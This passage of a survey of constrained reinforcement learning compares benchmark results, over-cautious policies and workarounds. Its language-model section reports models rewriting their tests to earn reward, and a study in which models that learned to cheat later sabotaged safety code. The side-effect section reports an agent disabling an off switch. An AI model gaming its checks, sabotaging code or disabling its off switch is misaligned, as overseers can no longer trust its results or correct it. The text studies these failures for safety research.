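| TRPO, episode ends when the budget is spent | 16.3 (22) | 7.1 (23) | 2,556 (0.1) |
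| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 13.0 (26) | 1.6 (14) | 2,946 (3) |
| P3O | 1.6 (31) | −0.1 (44) | 2,118 (28) |

On HalfCheetah, the constraint reduces return by more than half, but most of the constrained methods end up with similar returns. This is what one would expect if the loss comes mainly from the constraint rather than the method, since the limit forbids what the reward encourages. On Point Goal, the constrained returns range from 1.6 to 20.5 under the same limit. P3O lost nearly all of its return and still exceeded the limit.

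The cost limit can't explain all of the return that constrained methods lost on Car Goal, the task that looks like the best evidence for the view that constraints make policies weak. The unconstrained TRPO policy has a cost of 191, and the limit is 25. A designer could meet that limit by running the unconstrained policy in each episode with probability 25/191 and leaving the car parked otherwise. If a parked car earns no return and incurs no cost, the expected cost is 25 and the expected return is 4.2. Nobody would want this policy, but it meets the limit, and 14 of the 16 constrained methods scored below it.

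### Why enforcement goes wrong

On the cliff grid, a Lagrangian method could send the agent back and forth between two routes. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) suggests that these swings also reduce what the agent learns. A policy that keeps leaving the safe region has little time there to find safe behaviour that also earns high reward. Its critics, the networks that predict future reward and cost, have learned mainly from experience outside that region or near its edge, so they may be unreliable inside it.

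OmniSafe's *Case Study* attributes the swings of PPO with a multiplier to the difficulty of choosing the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. It found much smaller extremes of cost with the update rule by Stooke and colleagues. But smoother enforcement did not guarantee a better policy. In the benchmark, PPO with that rule scored 8.4 on Point Goal, compared with 13.0 with the ordinary multiplier.

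A limit of zero creates a different problem, because λ can then never fall. The update becomes λ ← λ + α J_C(π), and J_C(π) is never negative. On the cliff grid, the 15-step detour runs one row above the edge cells, and an agent that makes one move in ten at random will drop into those cells about once every four episodes. With α = 0.01, λ rises by about 0.0025 per round. After about 3,200 rounds it passes 8, which is forty times the value needed to make the agent choose the detour. The agent then does better to move up another row and take 17 steps. Once the random moves stop, however, the 15-step route never enters the edge cells, so the two extra steps bring no benefit in the training environment.

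Methods without a multiplier can also produce over-cautious policies. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes a robot that must reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs beside the water. If training keeps rewarding the robot for being further inside its safety limit, that reward can outweigh the goal, and the robot never reaches the rock. The paper's remedy is a safety bonus that levels off. Simulated running robots earned more reward with a low cap on the bonus, but they often broke the limit. With a higher cap, they mostly kept to it.

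Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep every update within the cost limit. If the policy is over the limit, CPO ignores the reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) explain in *SB-TRPO* how this can leave a policy stuck. The fastest way to cut cost may be to move to a corner without hazards, far from any goal. Getting back to the goal would temporarily increase cost, which CPO prevents.

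### When no violation is allowed

Kanwar and colleagues' own method, SB-TRPO, requires a smaller cost reduction at each step. It computes the update that reduces cost most and the update that raises reward most, then blends them so that the result achieves at least 75% of the greatest available cost reduction. Suppose the first update would cut cost by 4 and the second would raise it by 2. Blending five parts of the first with one part of the second cuts cost by 3, which meets the 75% requirement and still allows some improvement in reward. If the requirement were 100%, the method would behave like CPO.

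They compared SB-TRPO with 11 other constrained methods on eight tasks, with a cost limit of zero and 20 million training steps. They judged task completion partly from return and partly from videos of some of the trained policies. These are the results for Car Goal, level 2.

| Method | Return | Cost | Episodes without violation | Behaviour on video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 6.1 | 110 | 15% | seeks goals, reckless |
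| FOCOPS | 6.0 | 86 | 27% | not described |
| PPO with multiplier | 2.6 | 54 | 45% | seeks goals, reckless |
| SB-TRPO | 2.1 | 18 | 66% | productive, steers slowly round hazards |
| P3O | 0.73 | 40 | 52% | starting to navigate safely, sometimes reckless |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.29 | 16 | 75% | unproductive, unreliable near hazards |
| RCPO | 0.29 | 16 | 77% | not described |
| C3PO | −0.28 | 12 | 86% | avoids the area with the goals |
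| CPPO-PID | −0.79 | 23 | 69% | not described |
| CPO | −0.89 | 13 | 82% | avoids the area with the goals |
| PCPO | −0.95 | 17 | 77% | not described |
| C-TRPO | −2.1 | 8.5 | 89% | avoids the area with the goals |

A parked car would again score about 0 on both return and cost, so five of these methods did worse than parking on both. As Kanwar and colleagues say, SB-TRPO has the best balance of return and cost in the table. But it still exceeded the cost limit of zero in a third of its episodes, and its return is about 7% of the 32.2 that unconstrained TRPO earned in OmniSafe's tests of the same task. Kanwar and colleagues call this "meaningful task completion", which seems to overstate the result.

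Over-caution also depends on the task. On Car Circle, where a car earns reward by driving round a circle within boundaries, CPO shuffled back and forth near the centre and earned 0.96, while SB-TRPO earned 7.5 with almost no violations. On a task where a one-legged hopper must keep to a speed limit, CPO earned 880 and SB-TRPO 860, and both had almost no violations.

The comparison is harder to interpret because SB-TRPO ran without critics, while the other methods kept theirs. When Kanwar and colleagues added critics to SB-TRPO on Point Goal, its return rose from 2.4 to 5.0 and its cost from 18 to 25. Removing critics from CPO and C-TRPO had no clear effect. SB-TRPO's balance between safety and reward therefore depends partly on whether it uses critics, not only on its update rule. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which combines a Lagrange multiplier with planning in a learned model of the environment,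 also attributes poor results at low cost limits to inaccurate critics.

### A safety layer that slows learning

Blocked exploration is easiest to see when a shield changes the agent's actions during training, though penalties for invalid actions can discourage exploration too. ATACOM, a shield for robots, converts each proposed action into one that keeps the robot within its limits. It lets the robot move freely alongside a boundary but scales down movement at right angles to it. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this scaling applies to movement away from the boundary as well as toward it, so a robot that has come close to a wall has trouble getting away.

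The simplest case is a robot that moves along a line towards or away from a wall. At distance μ from the wall, the layer multiplies the commanded speed by

g / √(1 + g²), where g = exp(bμ) − 1

and b is a setting that determines how wide a margin the layer keeps. (This assumes that the layer represents its safe directions by vectors of length one.) With b = 10 per metre, the robot gets about 86% of its commanded speed at 10 centimetres from the wall and about 10% at 1 centimetre. The slowdown near the wall is useful when the robot is approaching. When it is backing away, it needs full speed, but it still gets only 10%.

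Directional constraints, which Magliano and colleagues introduced in July 2026, remove this symmetry. At each step, the layer calculates whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to each limit, and it ignores any limit the robot is moving away from. At 1 centimetre from the wall, an approaching robot would still get about 10% of its speed, but a retreating one would get nearly all of it. The safety guarantee is unchanged as long as the model of the robot and its limits is perfect.

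Magliano and colleagues tested this on two simulated air hockey robots and a drone that followed a moving target around an obstacle, with 15 training runs per method. In every task the agents learned faster than with the original layer, and their final performance was better overall. Violations were similar or lower, except early in training. On the larger air hockey arm, a KUKA iiwa industrial robot, faster play caused some small violations because the layer's model left out the motors' torque. When the agent had to learn the constraints from data, directional constraints helped if the policy controlled a smaller arm's velocity but had no clear effect if it controlled acceleration.

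The limits stayed the same, so these results show that part of the original loss came from the safety layer. Policies trained without constraints broke the limits but performed better on the drone task and on the smaller air hockey arm under acceleration control, though Magliano and colleagues describe the final performances as similar. On the KUKA arm, the unconstrained algorithm could not learn the task. The safety layer made learning possible there because it contains information about where the robot can usefully go.

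### How to tell the price from the rest

Defenders of constraints can reply that better algorithms will remove much of the loss. In one attempt, SGPC, the cost critic checks the policy's actions during training. When it predicts that an action is unsafe, SGPC samples nearby actions, looks for one with a lower predicted cost, and pulls the policy towards it. The strength of the pull never decreases, so it applies at full force if the policy's actions are predicted to be unsafe again. On a two-legged walker with a cost limit of 25, the algorithm SAC earned a reward of 920 with a cost of 27 when it used an ordinary multiplier, and a reward of 2,831 with a cost of 1.5 when it used SGPC.

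Much of that apparent recovery of 1,900 points may come from a weak baseline. OmniSafe's version of SAC with an ordinary multiplier earned 2,676 on the same task, with the same limit and number of training steps, at a cost of 31. The two teams' results for that algorithm differ even more on Car Goal, level 1, where OmniSafe reports a return of 10.8 and Liu and colleagues report 34.8, both after 3 million steps and at a cost near 25. Because implementations can differ this much, a low score from only one of them is poor evidence about the constraint's effect.

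Any policy that meets the limit puts a ceiling on the price, whichever algorithm produced it. Point Goal, level 1, is a good example. The best unconstrained return in OmniSafe's results is 27.3. Among the policies that Liu and colleagues tested, the best return was 26.8 at a cost below 25, 25.6 at a cost below 15, and 22.8 at a cost below 5. If 27.3 is close to the true maximum, the price is at most about 0.5, 1.7 and 4.5 respectively. CPO's loss of 7 points at a limit of 25 was therefore almost entirely recoverable. (The two teams may have used slightly different settings, so the decimals deserve little weight.)

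To show that some loss is *not* recoverable, one needs a ceiling on what any feasible policy could earn. The Lagrangian provides it. For any fixed λ ≥ 0,

best feasible return ≤ max over all π of [J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)]

because a feasible policy has J_C(π) ≤ d, so the subtracted term can only help it. On the cliff grid with d = 0 and λ = 0.1, the edge route is worth −14 and the detour −15. No feasible policy can therefore beat −14, and the price is at least 1. With λ = 0.2 the ceiling drops to −15, which the detour achieves, so the price is exactly 2. In larger problems the maximum on the right is itself the work of an imperfect learner, which makes the ceiling an estimate. Still, researchers could compute it with ordinary reinforcement learning at several fixed values of λ. For HalfCheetah, this would test whether the cluster of returns just below 3,000 really is the most that the speed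 limit allows.

Researchers could distinguish blocked exploration from faulty enforcement by starting the constrained learner from a good feasible policy obtained some other way. If the learner maintains that policy's return, the earlier difficulty was in finding the policy. If the return collapses, the enforcement is at fault.

### Tests in training conditions

Nearly all of these figures come from the conditions the policies trained in. Kanwar and colleagues averaged over the last 50 episodes of training. Liu and colleagues ran 500 fresh episodes per method with new random seeds, but on the same tasks. OmniSafe's benchmark doesn't change the tasks for testing either. The results therefore measure weakness but not robustness. Complaints that safety training reduces a language model's reasoning ability are hard to interpret for the same reason, if the only tests are on familiar kinds of problem.

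A policy that scores lower here may or may not be more robust under shift. A car that avoids every area with goals would probably respect its cost limit in an unfamiliar layout too, but it would still be useless. The SGPC walker, by contrast, performs well while using only 1.5 of its permitted cost of 25. On a benchmark without shift, the unused budget can only be lost return. On a slippery floor, it might keep the walker within its limit, as the margin on the Unitree humanoid was meant to do, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

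## The view that constraints produce workarounds

Some researchers expect capable learners to produce many workarounds, meaning behaviour that satisfies a constraint as written but defeats its purpose. A policy can stay within its cost limit, lose little return, and still do what the designer was trying to prevent. Most benchmarks of constrained learning report return and cost, which cannot be used to detect the problem because the policy does well on both.

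### The argument and its premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, set out the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the list of prohibited substances, and it starts looking for a new drug that isn't on the list. After later patches, it pays humans to administer heroin, and then plans an advertising campaign to get people to take it voluntarily. Each penalty removes one plan, but similar plans still score well for the same reason.

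Applied to a constrained policy, the argument has three premises:

1. The constraint limits something measurable that stands in for what the designer cares about.
2. The reward for the unwanted result is still there.
3. Training searches widely enough to find the best policy that the constraint permits.

If all three hold, the feasible set can contain harmful policies with zero cost. Training will favour one of them if no harmless feasible policy earns as much reward.

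A policy close to the forbidden one can be a good result. On the cliff grid, the 15-step detour is the nearest route the constraint permits, and it is what the designer wanted. A robot with a speed limit should likewise run just below it. These constraints work because reducing the measured quantity also reduces the harm. The argument's first premise is false when the measured quantity is itself the harm, as when a torque limit protects a motor from excessive torque.

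The premise about search depends on the task as well as the learner. Arbital limits the argument to domains too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives. In noughts and crosses, a designer can check every square, so a rule against playing in the centre has no hidden equivalents. The entry therefore recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. That would close many gaps, but it would also exclude good plans that nobody had thought to approve. Critics of constraints object to this loss of capability.

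A critic in the comments on the entry replies that sensible people won't build a system that maximises a stated goal minus ad hoc penalties, because it "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky answers that capable agents will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options, whatever their designers intended. The critic's reply gives little reassurance about constrained reinforcement learning, because a Lagrangian method does maximise a reward minus a penalty.

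### Walking without feet

The best-known robot example comes from evolutionary search. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. They described each gait by the share of time each foot spends on the ground, using five values from 0 to 100%. Six feet give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the algorithm searched in simulation for the fastest gait for each one. Each combination acted as a constraint, with speed as the reward.

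The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground. As Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the search found one anyway: the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. (The first few tenths of a second did not count, so the flip itself broke no rule.)

Nobody had told the robot to minimise foot contact, and Lehman and colleagues class the gait as an unexpected but valid solution. The team running the experiment wanted a variety of gaits, and this was one of them. It would have been a workaround if a designer had limited foot contact to get light and careful steps, for example.

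Evolutionary search varies its candidates at random and keeps the ones that score well, whereas reinforcement learning uses rewards to adjust a policy. This difference affects how quickly each method finds a gait, but not which gait scores highest within the constraint. A method based on reinforcement learning has produced much the same result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that researchers trained to move forward with as many patterns of foot contact as possible. Episodes of this task normally end when the torso drops below a set height. When the researchers removed that cutoff, the robot immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, barely touching the ground with either foot.

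In that case, a constraint had been preventing the odd gait. Torso height is a much better proxy for upright walking than foot contact.

The six-legged robot also complicates the claim that such gaits are a sign of fragility. The search filled about 13,000 of the combinations, and Cully and colleagues then damaged a real robot and let it try gaits from the collection. With one leg missing, it found a gait with a median speed of 0.21 metres per second, compared with about 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. It typically recovered in about a minute. In one such trial, many of the gaits that still worked had made little use of the missing leg, so a restriction that seemed pointless on an intact robot helped after damage. But the benefit came from having thousands of differently restricted gaits to choose from, and a single limit on foot contact would have supplied only one.

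Dharna and colleagues also retell an experiment in which two teams of reinforcement-learning agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena that at first had no boundary. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the arena and penalized agents for going outside it. The penalty did not apply to ramps, and in later play the hiders learned to push the seekers' ramps through the boundary at a corner, where the physics engine let them pass.

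### How a side-effect penalty can break a vase

Designers rarely know every kind of damage an agent could do, so some have tried to penalize side effects in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

where s′ is the state after its action, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the two differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An obvious baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode.

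Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where it will break. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. In the baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks. From then on, the agent is penalised at every step because the actual vase is intact. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which they call offsetting.

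Suppose the penalty for the difference is 1 point per step and the agent saves the vase with 18 steps left. If the agent leaves the vase safe, it earns 50 − 18 = 32 points. If it puts the vase back so that it breaks after 4 steps, it earns 50 − 4 = 46 points, so it has an incentive to put the vase back.

A stepwise baseline measures the agent's effect against what would have happened if it had done nothing on its *latest* step. The agent is penalized once, when it removes the vase and collects its reward of 50. After that, standing still matches the baseline and adds no penalty. Putting the vase back would add a second penalty, so the agent scores 49 if it leaves the vase safe and 48 if it puts it back. But a vase that has just gone back on the belt is still intact. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the futures that would follow from each state if the agent then did nothing, so that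 the second penalty reflects the coming breakage.

The experimenters scored each agent on a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designer wants and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. The agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Several penalties with the do-nothing-from-the-start baseline scored 0, even with the best of the eight β values tried for each. Here the constraint itself caused the harm, and the unconstrained agent was safer. Every penalty with the stepwise baseline did well.

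The same kind of penalty helped a lot on another grid, where the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner and leaves it stuck there permanently. The unpenalized agent took that path every time and scored 0. Agents penalized for how many states an action put out of reach, or for how much it changed the rewards they could still get, scored close to 1.

Fixing one fault often exposed another. With the do-nothing-from-the-start baseline, some versions prevented offsetting by penalizing only lost options and not new ones, but under those versions the agent disabled an off switch in another test. When any change in options was penalized, the agent left the switch alone but broke the vase again. A simpler measure passed both of those tests but let the agent jam the box in the corner. No penalty with that baseline passed all three tests.

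The stepwise baseline also has a gap, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would crash the car and spill the coffee in it, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving.

### Is it only a badly written constraint?

The natural reply is that a workaround exposes a poorly written constraint, and that designers should write a better one. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows what a perfect one looks like. A cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells earns reward when a sensor stops seeing dirt in any of four dirty cells. The robot can take dirt to a bin, which is the real task, or cover it with a rug. It can also pick up dirt and never deliver it. Osei sets a cost of 1 for each covered cell and 1 for a load still in the robot's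 possession at the end. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor must have gone one of these ways, so

sensor gain = loads delivered + cost

If a hard limit keeps the cost at or below K in every episode, the robot must deliver at least the sensor gain minus K. It can't work around the limit, because the cost measures the entire gap between the reward and the real task.

The agent trained on the sensor alone delivered nothing and covered two cells. With a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, the agent covered nothing and delivered two loads, though it was still holding a third at the end. This result also depended on demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, once the demonstrations had dropped out of the agent's memory, its performance on the real task fell back towards that of the unpenalized agent. Covering dirt takes one action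 that random exploration soon finds, while delivering it takes a long sequence, so a constraint can remove the incentive to cheat without making the honest solution easier to discover.

Osei could write this cost function because the grid allows so few ways to fool the sensor. The grid is similar to the noughts-and-crosses case, and few real tasks are like either.

When nobody can list the possible workarounds, constraining the outcome leaves less room for them than constraining a proxy. In an example collected by Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria, who studies self-copying computer programs that evolve, wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. He ran each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it outpaced its parent. Programs evolved that stopped copying when they received the test's inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs to match ordinary conditions, and programs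 evolved that used their speed-up only part of the time, so some passed the test. He finally succeeded by measuring the copying rate in the environment where the programs lived, which removed the difference between test and use that the earlier workarounds had depended on.

A penalty for making states unreachable should be harder to evade than a list of forbidden actions, because it applies however the agent makes them unreachable. But the exact version that Krakovna and colleagues used requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other, and a perfect model of what inaction would lead to. Nobody can compute these for environments much larger than their grids.

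Benchmarks of safe reinforcement learning still rely mostly on proxies. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost when a robot exceeds a speed, leaves a region, rises above a height or touches the ground with the wrong limb. In one task, a spider-like robot must keep certain legs raised, and the number of legs increases with each level of difficulty. The robot might satisfy that rule by turning onto its back, as the elbow-walker did. If so, it would count as safe, because *CRAX* defines a safe policy as one whose average cost per episode stays below 25.

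Clear reports of agents exploiting the cost function of such a benchmark seem to be scarce. This is only weak evidence that exploitation is rare, because a successful workaround looks like a good result in a table of returns and costs. Finding one requires watching the policy. In one case, researchers watching videos found that several low-cost driving policies avoided the area with the goals.

### Forbidden and permitted shortcuts in language models

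Language models offer a clearer test, because a designer can forbid a shortcut in words while training still rewards it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine some given numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. The model receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and can edit both. It earns reward if the test passes, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test. Rewriting the test is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured.

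Only two of eight models trained this way learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, of which 1.2% happened to cheat. After further reinforcement learning, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96% of problems, while another model of similar size, Llama3.1-8B, almost never did. Whether training produces a workaround therefore depends heavily on the model and its earlier training data.

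The researchers tried several remedies on the Qwen model. Two prompts forbade tampering with the tests, one more strictly than the other. In inoculation prompting, the researchers instead told the model to exploit the loophole during training and removed that instruction afterwards. Both approaches brought cheating below 20%. But the share of puzzles the model really solved fell to zero under the stricter prohibition and settled near 40% under the milder one. With inoculation, that share also fell early in training, then partly recovered. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning gave the best result, about 78%.

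A third approach was to subtract a penalty p from the reward for each detected cheat. Cheating still earned 1 − p, while an honest failure earned nothing. A cheat therefore has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the model's chance of solving the puzzle honestly is below 1 − p, which is 75% at the smallest penalty tested and 25% at the largest. Larger penalties suppressed cheating better, and the model kept improving at the real task.

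The penalty also had an effect outside the puzzle. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the original model cheated in 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. After training on the puzzle without a penalty, this rose to 38%, and increasing the penalty brought it down to 15%. On a second set of programming problems, the penalty reduced cheating from 14% to 3%. The form of cheating had changed as well: on HumanEval, models copied expected answers into their code instead of rewriting the test. A penalty for one trick had thus reduced a different one in new conditions, although on HumanEval the model still cheated five times as often as it had before any of this training. (Another language model did the judging, with moderate to substantial agreement with human judges.)

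According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), permission might help because inoculation ties the bad behaviour to prompts that ask for it, and ordinary prompts don't ask for it. A prohibition can have the opposite effect if the model breaks it and is rewarded anyway, because training then strengthens rule-breaking. This would matter less for a prohibition that the model nearly always obeys. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the instructions that best elicited the bad behaviour before training also tended to work best when used during training.

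Khalifa and colleagues summarize a November 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings. Anthropic's researchers applied inoculation prompting to this problem, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites later work in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking, and other work that attributes part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt, regardless of its content. If that is right, permitting cheating rather than forbidding it accounts for only some of the improvement.

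### Brittle or merely unwanted

Whether a workaround survives a change of conditions depends on what it exploits. A hider can push a ramp through a wall only if the physics engine has an error, so a policy that relies on this will fail in environments without that error. Hiding a mess under a rug stops working once the sensor can see underneath it, and code that contains only the answers to visible tests fails the hidden ones. These policies are brittle because their return drops sharply when conditions change.

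The agent that breaks the vase exploits only the penalty's formula. It would do the same on a longer belt or with a different vase, and a robustness test that recorded only its reward and penalty would not reveal the problem. The elbow-walker is probably closer to this case than to the ramp case, since its gait involves no known simulator bug. That gait might be steady but still useless if the robot had to carry a camera on its back.

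To detect a workaround that is stable but unwanted, researchers need to measure separately whether the policy achieves the constraint's purpose, both in training conditions and under distribution shift. Osei could count delivered loads, and Khalifa and colleagues could check the arithmetic, only because they chose tasks simple enough to score exactly.

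## Do safety limits hold when the environment changes?

A policy can exceed its cost limit in use, even if the cost measures exactly the right harm, because training enforces the limit only in the training environment. Suppose an agent chooses between a risky route, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and a safe route, with a reward of 6 and no cost. Its expected cost must not exceed 0.25. If it takes the risky route with probability q, its expected reward is 6 + 4q and its expected cost is q. The best policy within the limit takes the risky route a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of 7. The Lagrange multiplier is 4, the penalty per unit of cost that makes the two routes equally good (10 − 4 = 6).

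After training, the risky route's cost doubles, which raises the policy's expected cost to 0.5, twice the limit. Its return is still 7, so someone monitoring only the reward would miss the violation.

### Why the best policy has nothing to spare

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a constrained problem "tempting" if some policy that breaks the limit earns more reward than the best policy that obeys it. They prove that in a tempting problem, the best policy that obeys the limit has an expected cost equal to the limit.

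To see why, suppose the optimal policy's expected cost were below the limit. The agent could then toss a weighted coin before each episode, following a tempting policy on heads and the original policy on tails. If heads were rare enough, the expected cost would stay within the limit and the expected return would rise, so the original policy would not have been optimal. The proof therefore needs policies that can remember a coin toss, and the equality holds on average, not in each episode. For the same reason, the walker on the cliff grid that tossed a coin under a limit of 5 had an average cost of exactly 5.

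A policy that only just meets its limit will exceed it as soon as conditions get slightly worse. But an agent trained without the limit would take the risky route every time, and its expected cost would rise from 1 to 2. After the same change, the constrained policy's expected cost would be only a quarter as high. Without results for an unconstrained policy, a broken limit in new conditions therefore doesn't show that constraints make policies less robust.

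### The price of a margin

The obvious remedy is to train with a tighter limit than the one the agent must meet. With a training limit of 0.125, the agent takes the risky route one time in eight and earns 6.5. When the cost doubles, its expected cost is exactly 0.25.

The margin lowers the return by 0.5, which is the multiplier times the amount of tightening (4 × 0.125). In larger problems this rule holds only for small changes, but a designer who has trained once can use it to estimate roughly how much a margin will lower the return. A margin tends to lower the return more as the limit gets tighter, as it did in the SGPC results on Point Goal.

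A margin covers only some changes. If the risky route's cost triples, the policy with the margin has an expected cost of 0.375, which exceeds the limit. If the safe route's cost rises to 0.3 per trip, no mixture of the two routes meets the limit. If nothing changes, the agent has given up 0.5 for no benefit. A designer who knew that the risky route's cost would double could have got the same policy by training with a cost of 2 and the original limit. Choosing a margin therefore means guessing what will change, as does choosing the penalty for walking along the cliff edge.

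### Attacks on what the policy sees

To test how small a disturbance can break a limit, Liu and colleagues altered what the policy observed, within a small range ε, and left the environment unchanged. They trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots on two tasks, using PPO with the damped multiplier of Stooke and colleagues. In one task, the robots ran between two boundaries under a speed limit. In the other, they earned reward for circling but had to stay inside a zone smaller than the target circle. Without disturbance, the average cost was below 5 in every task.

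One attack chose the false observation that would raise the cost most. Another chose the one that would raise the *reward* most, which sounds like a favour to the agent. In a tempting problem, though, anything that lifts the return above that of the best feasible policy must break the limit. On the car's running task, the reward attack raised the return from 561 to 625 and the cost from 0.2 to 184. An older attack, which changes the policy's actions as much as possible, lowered the reward but did little to raise the cost, perhaps because a robot that performs badly stays away from the risky regions. (On two of the three circling tasks the reward attack lowered the return as well, so an operator might have noticed it there.)

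These policies had almost no cost before the attack, so having used up the cost limit can't be the whole explanation. But a cost that stays at zero until the robot crosses a line doesn't penalize it for staying close to the line. A robot can run just under its speed limit at no cost, and a small error in its speed estimate then puts it over. Panchal and colleagues used a penalty that starts before the limit is reached, which is meant to prevent this.

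Liu and colleagues also bound the damage. For a policy that meets a limit d without disturbance, the expected cost under attack is at most

d + 2LεC · [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] · [p + γ/(1 − γ)]

L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, the most that its action probabilities can change per unit of change in its observation. C is the largest cost of a single step, and p is the largest chance of entering an unsafe state in one step. If the policy ignores its observations (L = 0) or nobody disturbs them (ε = 0), the bound is d. Like Andam and colleagues' bound on lost return, it is lower for smoother policies but rarely low enough to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, and for a small limit the bound is below 100 only if Lε is less than about 0.0025.

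In the experiments, running an attack throughout training worked, but penalizing sharp reactions was not enough. When the car was attacked, the penalty cut its cost on the running task from 184 to about 12, but its cost on the circling task was 94, no better than without the penalty. Training with random noise in the observations left the cost on the running task at 184. The table compares ordinary constrained training with training under the reward attack.

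| Task | Ordinary: undisturbed return | Ordinary: cost under attack | Attacked in training: undisturbed return | Attacked in training: cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 | 184 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone, running | 346 | 79 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Four-legged, running | 703 | 121 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car, circling | 447 | 89 | 275 | 1.7 |
| Drone, circling | 707 | 20 | 358 | 2.4 |
| Four-legged, circling | 187 | 81 | 123 | 3.0 |

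The new policies lost between 11% and 49% of their undisturbed return in exchange for this protection. All the policies were trained with a cost limit, so the results again don't show how they compare with unconstrained policies.

Andam and colleagues later studied false observations, but they measured lost return rather than violations of the safety limits. Chen, Hu and colleagues did measure violations, but in their work the physics changed rather than the observations.

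### Eight algorithms and one patient each

An adversary's disturbances may be much worse than anything a policy encounters in ordinary use. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests a more common change, a new patient. In its diabetes simulator, the policy receives a glucose reading and 13 other measurements every five minutes, and recommends insulin doses and meals. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb food, and the policy can't observe either trait.

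Kwon and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms, including CPO and PPO with a multiplier. They used each algorithm to train a separate policy for each of nine patient groups: type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. They trained each policy on only one virtual patient, because data on real patients is scarce. Training lasted five million steps, or about 17,000 simulated days. They then tested the policy on the nine other patients in its group without further training.

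The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The risk index measures how dangerous the readings are and counts low glucose more heavily than high. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
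|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO with multiplier | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range on new patients, or two to three hours a day. All seven had met the study's example targets of more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5 on the training patients, but none did on the new ones. The eighth, PCPO, did not get worse, but it had never learned the task.

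Doing better in training helped only a little with new patients. The seven algorithms differed by up to 6.6 points on the training patients and 3.6 on the new ones. All seven had also trained with a small entropy bonus, but any robustness it added was not enough.

Training episodes lasted one day, but the results for both the training patients and the test patients come from seven-day episodes, according to an appendix. Mistakes can build up over a week, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the two sets of figures differ in the patients and not in the length of the test.

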